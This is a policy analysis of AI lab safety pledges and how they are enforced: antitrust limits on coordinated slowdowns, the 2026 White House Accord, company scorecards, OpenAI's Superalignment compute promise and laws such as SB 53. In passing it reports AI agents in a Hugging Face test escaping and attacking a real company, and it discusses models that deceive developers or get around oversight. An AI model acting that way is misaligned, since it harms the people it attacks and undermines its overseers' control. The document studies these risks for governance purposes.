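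The law allows many other kinds of cooperation. Any company may decide on its own to slow down. Companies may ask Congress for rules that bind them all. They can usually do safety research together if each sets its own timetable, and a federal statute on joint research protects them, though only partially according to Holland & Knight. A shared safety standard is harder to classify, because a demanding test may delay a release even if nobody agreed to a delay.

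The stop-and-assist clause could also raise antitrust problems, since OpenAI would be agreeing with a competitor to leave the market. OpenAI would be safer stopping on its own first, then helping the other company through a licence or merger that regulators could review.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the leaders' statements of September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint traces the coordination to the employees' statement in July. The plaintiffs accept that AI is dangerous, and their lawyer says it "could kill us all" if private deals between companies govern its safety.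 They do not object to a company slowing down alone or, according to Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit*, to the companies asking for an exemption.

The suit looks weak on what the companies agreed to, because four executives said publicly that the industry should slow down but none named a speed, a date or a limit. An agreement with specific terms would be easier to challenge in court, so the law most strongly discourages the labs from the kind of cooperation that would have a practical effect.

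Amodei foresaw this and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. Altman, by contrast, said "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He is right about evaluators and most safety research, but probably wrong if he also meant a joint limit on the rate of progress.

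### The White House Accord

The government's answer came on September 29, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company undertakes to do four things:

1. Monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
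2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this, with reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

In the accord quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories agreed to meet to set standards and acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

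The Accord has no legal force. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and decide how much to show. The text provides no penalty for a company that does nothing.

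The Accord requires the most change from the companies that had the least safety oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees on their boards, while xAI does not appear to have announced one. Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step", and for Meta and xAI it may be. But none of the four commitments requires a company to slow its AI development or tell the others how fast it is progressing. The Accord adopted Amodei's first step and, from his second, only the part about common standards. The signatories do not appear to have published any common standard by early December.

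The Accord doesn't include the antitrust exemption that Amodei wanted either. A friendly White House makes a federal lawsuit less likely, but private plaintiffs can still sue. Holland & Knight cite a 1940 price-fixing case in which oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

### Slowing down with China

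Amodei's third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He also wants the United States to keep its lead over China through controls on chips and measures against copying American models. The New Indian Express sees a contradiction in asking a country to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims can be compatible if the lead is what allows the United States to slow down, but it's a difficult offer to put to Beijing.

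Chinese state media rejected the plan. China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Verification would be a problem even with goodwill. Amodei's model for a "speed limit" on self-improving AI is SALT, the American and Soviet agreements that capped nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but The New Indian Express objects that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It suggests the 1963 test ban treaty as a better guide, because the treaty banned the nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance and left out underground tests, which they could not. On that reasoning,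 the low levels are a better place to start than a speed limit, though a secret weapons project would also be hard to detect.

The one modest result came in September, when the White House took steps with China towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If the preprint is right that a trailing competitor slows down once it takes the danger seriously, sharing evidence of accidents this way could do more than another round of chip controls.

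### Fourteen days

No lab has announced a joint limit on the pace of development, and by November 30 Amodei had turned mainly to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit among other rules. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work.

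Anthropic is trying a shorter version by itself, which it calls an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from dangerous ones, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

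He has a point about the size, but Anthropic's offer was unilateral, and in the example above a company that slows alone does badly. It would have been more useful for Anthropic to offer to wait 60 days if its closest competitors publicly did the same, though its lawyers might have objected.

Amodei has another way to influence competitors, which avoids antitrust objections because it needs no agreement. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he tells them to mention this to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But he admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff if even Anthropic's precautions are inadequate, because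 rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices.

### Those who want no coordination

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects more carefully than Trump, who calls the danger a "hoax". It complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at his warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. It also points out that the Hugging Face agents were in a test with safeguards deliberately switched off. These points are fair criticism of the forecast, but they are less persuasive as a reason to do nothing, because the agents got out of the test and attacked a real company.

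Il Foglio also suspects a commercial motive. A company that accepts a costly rule can gain from it if the state then imposes the rule on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* similarly argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies while Anthropic could easily afford it. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, which partly answers this objection, but a start-up would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor, and Anthropic would benefit from that. The motive matters less than the terms, and an agreement that the leading labs drafted among themselves would deserve more suspicion than a law that their smaller competitors had a chance to oppose.

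Others worry about losing to China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". If only winning mattered, hardly any agreement to slow down would be rational, and the KU Leuven model gives the same result. Neither statement accounts for the possibility that the winner loses control of the AI it has built, which is the reason the labs gave for wanting to slow down.

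## Scoring companies against their pledges

The White House Accord of 2026 has no common auditor, so nobody has the job of telling the public whether its signatories are keeping it. The government also set up no way to monitor the White House commitments it collected in 2023. Academics and nonprofits have tried to fill this gap by grading the companies, mostly on what the companies publish about themselves.

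### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The most detailed attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The eight commitments are too vague to grade as written, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators. The three indicators for protecting model weights, for example, are whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits access to staff who need it. Each indicator is worth one point, and a company's overall score is the share of the 30 points it earns.

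The researchers counted only evidence that the company itself had made public by the end of 2024, which ruled out press reports and leaks. They read blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find pages they had missed. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. The whole group settled the rest by discussion. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blame much of it on the wording of the commitments.

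OpenAI came first with 25 points, or 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 4 points, or 13.3 per cent. The 16 companies earned 256 of 480 points, an average of 53.3 per cent. (The average is 54 per cent in the abstract of Wang and colleagues' conference version.) All of them reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise the models. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

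### OpenAI's score for protecting its models

The companies did worst on securing model weights. OpenAI's score shows how the method works:

| Indicator | Evidence from OpenAI | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environment for the weights | It created secure research environments | 1 |
| Programme to detect insider threats | None found | 0 |
| Access limited to staff who need it | An internal service controls who can reach the weights | 1 |

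Two points out of three make 66.7 per cent. Anthropic and Microsoft got the same score, and no developer of frontier models did better.

Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a software company they did not consider a frontier developer. In their detailed table, they gave Palantir all three points by default. The 16 companies total 11 points out of 48 (22.9 per cent) with Palantir's points and 8 (16.7 per cent) without them. The lower figure is more informative, because Palantir's points don't reflect anything it did to protect a model.

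Anthropic was the only developer to get the point for an insider-threat programme. The score dates from 2024, before the company excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards.

### Early and late signatories

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for those that signed in September. The two extra months can't explain much of this gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. But Inflection, which also signed in July, scored only 36.7 per cent.

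Scores differ even more between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7. Membership itself earned a company two points for sharing information, but those points account for only 6.7 percentage points of the gap of almost 34. The forum may have helped its members improve, or it may simply have attracted large developers that already had safety teams and published long reports about their models.

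### Grades from campaigners

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, appears to be the latest, and grades nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it has its own view, but it doesn't set the grades alone. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the previous edition, describes an independent panel of experts. The evidence includes a voluntary company survey, which five leading companies answered for the first time in that edition.

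No company got better than a C+ in July. Anthropic scored 2.66, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, which is 0.02 short of a C+, so the lower grade may exaggerate how much it slipped. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

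Two trackers follow the Seoul commitments, under which 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which companies have published one. By March 2025, the month after the deadline, it included at least ten of the original 16. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, also judged what the frameworks contained. It found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Meta and xAI are on METR's list because they published frameworks, but a published framework can leave out something the company promised to include. The Midas Project credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

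| Company | White House study, to end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Midas Project, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) | Addresses serious risks |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) | Addresses serious risks |
| Google | 76.7% | C (2.01) | Addresses serious risks |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) | Fell short of the full promise |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | Fell short of the full promise |
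| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) | Fell short of the full promise |

The Midas Project's verdict is old by now, because several of these companies have since revised their frameworks.

The scorecards rank the companies in mostly the same order. They differ mainly on first place, depending on what each one counts. One of the White House commitments is to support work on society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer, and to teach people about AI. OpenAI got two of the three points for this and Anthropic got none. Without it, Anthropic would lead the White House study with 24 points out of 27 (88.9 per cent) to OpenAI's 23 (85.2 per cent). The AI Safety Index has a separate grade for governance and accountability, where Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C.

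The scorecards also measure different things. Wang and colleagues score companies against a fixed text, the 2023 White House commitments that the companies signed. The AI Safety Index grades safety practices in general, including ones a company never promised, so a bad grade isn't evidence of a broken pledge. But its reviewers can notice when a pledge disappears. In July they said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios. The White House study could not have recorded this, because the 2023 text contains no promise to pause. That kind of study also leaves out companies that didn't sign, such as xAI and Mistral.

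### Rewarding disclosure

A score based on public documents measures what a company discloses, which may differ from what it does. Salesforce ran 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because its documents did not show that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. It may have tested for all three. A company with weaker tests and a more detailed report would have scored higher.

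Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero doesn't establish a breach, since only one of the eight commitments is about public reporting and a company could keep the other seven without publishing any proof. They still consider the method appropriate because the companies made the pledges publicly and say they support transparency. They also argue that it is fair to companies, because each controls its own score by deciding what to publish.

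This is a good answer for most of the indicators, but a weaker one for those on the security of model weights, where a detailed account could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably say more without putting their models at risk. They are right about facts as basic as whether an insider programme exists, since knowing that would help a thief very little.

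They also propose that companies report what they did to fulfil a commitment six months after making it. Companies should state in these reports whether they changed anything or were already doing what they pledged, because no scorecard can currently separate the two. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done. But readers still have to trust the company that such a page is accurate, and only an audit with internal access could check.

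### Equal weights and easy points

The White House study awards one point for a programme to catch insiders stealing a model and one point for a list of the model's appropriate uses, although a stolen frontier model could do far more harm than a missing list. OpenAI earned neither point. Meta scored zero on securing its model weights but still got 66.7 per cent overall, tied with Amazon.

Wang and colleagues also gave full marks for watermarking to companies whose models produce no sound or images, which is how Anthropic got four of its 24 points. If those four indicators were excluded, Anthropic would have 20 points out of 26, or 76.9 per cent, almost exactly Google's score.

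An alternative would be to judge each company by the commitment on which it scored lowest. OpenAI would still lead with 67 per cent, but Anthropic would fall to zero, because it got no points for supporting work on society's greatest challenges. That seems worse than averaging, because it would treat a lack of educational programmes as seriously as a complete failure to test for dangerous abilities. Any fair weighting has to depend on how much harm each failure could do, and the commitments contain no guidance on this.

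Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no scoring may be "reductive", but they have published the justification for every score, so critics can apply their own weights. The AI Safety Index gives each area a letter grade, which makes it easier to see a serious weakness that the overall grade would hide. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers catastrophic risks from very powerful AI. In that area, OpenAI also got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the grades don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

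Vague pledges are easy to meet. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues explain that they credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere, because they found no stricter test in the text. They question whether such general commitments are meaningful, and recommend that future ones specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.

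### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

A pledge should be easier to check if it includes a number. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Two of its best-known researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would lead the team. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. AI researchers need compute, which is computing power mostly from specialised chips, to run large experiments.

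OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, even though the team was far below its promised share. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

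OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's public criticism. They thanked him and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". The passages Kahn quotes from their reply do not mention the 20 per cent.

It would be hard to prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because the wording allows very different amounts. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate its share, and listed several possibilities. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, an invented number, and count one chip running for a year as one chip-year:

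| Reading of the promise | First year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 2,000 chip-years | 8,000 chip-years |
| 5% every year | 500 chip-years | 2,000 chip-years |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 100 chip-years | 2,000 chip-years |

On the last reading, a team that got 1 or 2 per cent in its first year was on schedule. The four years don't end until July 2027. The promise covers only the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which is probably a small part of what it has now, so the promised amount has become much easier to supply. OpenAI also wrote in the same announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. It may already have used the full amount on alignment research without saying so.

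These readings are generous to OpenAI. It promised the compute while announcing and recruiting for a new team, and a researcher who joined would reasonably have expected more than 1 or 2 per cent. Disbanding the team in the first year also fits poorly with a plan to provide most of the compute in the fourth. The accounts of a shortage are credible, since they come from several people and one of the team's leaders said much the same under his own name.

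Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise of compute for the Superalignment team. They would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much the team received, what other work counted toward the promise and when the rest was due. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of this. It could have avoided the problem by promising a number of chip-hours per quarter and reporting the total used, or by letting an auditor confirm the total if the figures were commercially sensitive.

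The people who knew had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He also said that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing its paperwork.

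None of this affected OpenAI's score in the White House study. Wang and colleagues used evidence up to the end of 2024, seven months after Kahn's report, but they excluded journalism, and the 20 per cent pledge was not one of the White House commitments. OpenAI got its point for advancing AI safety research because it had written the Preparedness Framework.

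## Pledges that law or contract can enforce

Outsiders had no obvious way to make OpenAI deliver the computing power it promised its Superalignment team. They have more leverage over pledges that a company puts in a contract, its corporate charter or a document for investors, because somebody may be able to sue if the company breaks them. Some new laws also require developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

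| Route | Who can act | Against what | Possible consequence | Use against AI labs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring agreements | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Breach of OpenAI's commitments | Lawsuit to make OpenAI comply | No public case |
| Delaware PBC law | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors who neglect the public purpose | Court order | No known case |
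| Charity law | Mainly attorneys general | Misuse of charitable assets | Return of money, changes in leadership | Musk v. Altman, dismissed as too late |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | False statements that matter to investors | Damages and fines | No known case over a safety pledge |
| Consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Orders, with fines for breaking them | Inquiry under way in 2026 |
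| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Breach of a company's own published framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Public complaint, no known penalty |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of duties for general-purpose models | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known fine |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | False statements or missing reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

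### What the attorneys general could do

Not For Private Gain's point-by-point list of OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware mentions no fine for breaking one. A state would probably have to ask a court to order OpenAI to comply.

The attorneys general have good access to information. OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly, and California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Those experts could answer questions that a state lawyer may be unable to, such as whether OpenAI's test environments were secure.

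Some commitments would be much easier to enforce than others. If OpenAI's annual report is overdue, a state only has to show that it hasn't been published. The duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions is harder to enforce, because a state would need evidence of what the directors were thinking. And because that duty binds directors, there may have been no decision to challenge if staff decided to resume the cybersecurity tests on July 7 without asking the board.

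Neither state has publicly accused OpenAI of a breach. They may be pressing the company in private, but nothing about their meetings is public. The coalition can only publish its findings and hope the states act on them.

If OpenAI Group ignored the Safety and Security Committee's approval right, the Foundation could presumably sue under its contract with the company. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be suing a company they direct.

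### The price of a shareholder lawsuit

To sue the directors of a Delaware PBC, shareholders must together hold at least 2 per cent of its shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 per cent.

This makes a large difference at companies of this size. OpenAI isn't listed, and the Foundation's stake of roughly 22 to 26 per cent is worth close to $200 billion, so the 2 per cent needed to sue would be worth about $15 billion to $18 billion. At Anthropic, listed since November, $2 million of stock is enough. Its employees hold an average of about $44 million each, so many of them could probably sue alone. They are also the shareholders most likely to know what happened before a risky release.

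The shareholders would find it harder to win the suit. Delaware law protects a director's decision if the director was informed and disinterested, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. If Anthropic's staff recommended two more months of tests, and the directors read the recommendation but released the model anyway because defenders needed it, a court would probably accept their decision. The shareholders would have a better case if the directors had never asked about the tests.

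Experts cited by Boston 25 News say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Most shareholders have little reason to sue a company for making too much money. The few listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, offer little guidance because they are far smaller than Anthropic.

The OpenAI Foundation is an exception, since it is a large shareholder whose directors owe their duty to the mission. It easily meets the 2 per cent requirement to sue, but it is unlikely to do so because its board overlaps with the company's.

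### False statements to investors and the public

Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement if it was important to their decision and cost them money. The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, can bring its own case. Both have to show that the company misled investors about a model, but not that the model was dangerous.

Whether a pledge can be enforced depends heavily on its wording. Suppose a company told investors that it monitored every test in which a model used tools, knowing this was false. If an unmonitored model then caused an accident and the share price fell, the investors could have a strong claim. A company that said it "strives" to develop AI responsibly would be much safer from such a claim. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words weren't legally binding, according to the Associated Press story.

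Warnings also protect a company. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it could not assure them it would achieve its purpose, which makes it harder for a shareholder to claim that it promised success. But securities law can lead a company to disclose more. Anthropic's November amendment on automated AI research may be an example, since a company can be sued for leaving an outdated statement about a major risk in its prospectus.

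The SEC has punished false claims about AI, though on a small scale. In March 2024 two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. There seems to be no comparable case about a frontier lab's safety practices.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers against unfair and deceptive conduct, so it could act if a lab misled its customers about safety. On September 30, 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The agency does not appear to have announced any findings. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can order the company to change its conduct and seek fines if the company disobeys.

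### Musk v. Altman

The biggest attempt to enforce a lab's founding mission ended without a decision on whether the lab had violated that mission. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, claimed in a lawsuit that its leaders had turned a charity into a business. According to Michigan Public (2026), a win could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company.

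On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims (Fortune, 2026). *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he knew about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it two days later. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust if they found that claim too late.

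Musk and OpenAI disputed the timing of the alleged breach. OpenAI said that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. According to the Daily Journal, Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or that he at least didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its cap on profits. The judge twice declined to settle the question of timing before trial and left it to the jury.

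A company can move away from its mission in small steps over many years, so a donor may have no clear breach to point to until the deadline for suing has passed.

Musk also had trouble showing that he was entitled to sue. OpenAI (2026) said in a court filing that the judge had dismissed the claims he brought on behalf of the nonprofit because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring them. He had asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. OpenAI told the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) that the attorney general had refused.

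That left Musk with claims based on his own donations. OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion to end the case before trial that he had no standing for these claims either and that there was no charitable trust to enforce. Its lawyer told the jury that the money had come without conditions. The jury never had to decide this, so the case doesn't settle whether a donor can enforce the purpose for which a lab accepted a gift.

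The attorneys general, without going to trial, achieved more than Musk. In November 2024 Musk asked the court to block an early version of the restructuring, partly because neither state had approved it, and the judge refused. In October 2025 the two states obtained OpenAI's commitments through negotiation. Musk's lawsuit did produce Kolter's testimony about the safety committee.

The case isn't over. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language analysis that follows it into August 2026, reports that Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal early, but the court had not granted one and he had not filed an appeal. The rest of the case is mostly a dispute over competition between OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, along with OpenAI's counterclaims. The judge has appointed a mediator, so the parties may settle. The remaining claims are unlikely to establish what OpenAI owes to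 its original mission.

### Laws about a company's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover subjects such as outside assessments and internal use of models, but for most of them the law sets no minimum standard and the company describes its own approach.

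Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A public finding that a lab had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

The EU AI Act has similar requirements but much larger penalties. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026. A fine of 3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be almost $1 billion. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

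New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model and requires developers to register from November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits, but it was probably still a bill in June 2026. That month, the Institute for Security and Technology grouped it with the Californian and New York laws as "recent and pending" when describing OpenAI's June 2 proposal to write these state laws into federal law. OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism". A federal law could be good for safety if Congress kept the audits, and OpenAI would also benefit from having one set of rules.

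### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had violated SB 53, then five weeks old, by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required.

The dispute is about one row of a table in that framework. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the row requires strong safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". Another column of the same row describes the danger of a model that can get around OpenAI's controls, and links this danger to "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

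OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that its tests had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The wording supports the critics' reading, because the column that lists the required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category, though this appears in a list of possible responses to long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to escape. But if OpenAI meant the requirement to apply only to models with long-range autonomy, it should have said so next to the requirement.

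California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any action over the release, so nobody knows whether a company can rely on its own interpretation of an ambiguous promise or whether a court would choose the more protective reading.

### Two frameworks at OpenAI

On May 28, less than four months after the Codex release, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now designates as its framework under SB 53. The document is also the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU code. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

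The two documents share some definitions. Their descriptions of the most dangerous level of hacking ability are almost word for word the same, although one document calls it Critical and the other calls it Tier 3. They differ in what happens next:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Halting development | At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | No equivalent; if the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI "may" approve continued development |
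| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if a release warrants it and testing is "available and feasible" | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
| Internal use | Covers major new agents, High cyber models in large-scale use and all Critical models | Covers models "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight |

The biggest difference is that the newer document sets no rule for halting Astra's development. Astra, which OpenAI designated as Critical, would be in Tier 3, and OpenAI could continue developing it if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. If OpenAI judged the risk too high, the document commits it only to not deploying the model.

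The two documents differ less on outside testing than Not For Private Gain suggests. The older promise sounds firmer, but OpenAI decides whether a release warrants deeper tests and whether they are feasible. An executive who didn't want outside testers could probably avoid them under either document.

The difference on internal use is more serious, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during tests of unreleased models. The newer document covers some internal risks from models that get around oversight, so it might apply to a similar incident, but it doesn't specify which cases it covers.

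Not For Private Gain also criticizes the newer document for leaving out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. This is only partly fair, because the newer document mentions the group's recommendations and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes release decisions. A lawyer might argue that this reference makes those details enforceable.

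The newer document goes further in some places. It applies to incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than in the older document. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, though OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as "exploratory". OpenAI must also publish the reasons for any important change within 30 days and consider every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating.

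### Why the legal text is weaker

OpenAI says it designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements". It wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. This is not dishonest, since companies in many industries keep internal standards stricter than the law, and OpenAI said openly that it was doing so.

But the arrangement also protects OpenAI from its own promises. Under SB 53, a company gets no obvious legal benefit from promising more than the law requires, and the attorney general could accuse it of breaking any extra promise it makes. A careful lawyer would advise leaving such promises out. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the newer document, whereas the Safety Advisory Group advises on changes to the older one.

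The differences support this explanation. The newer document is broader mostly where the law or the EU code requires it, as with the lower threshold for harm and the added risks. It is weaker on halting development, where SB 53 lets the company choose its own rule. The document written for SB 53 doesn't require misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use, so critics repeating the Codex complaint now could not cite such a requirement in it.

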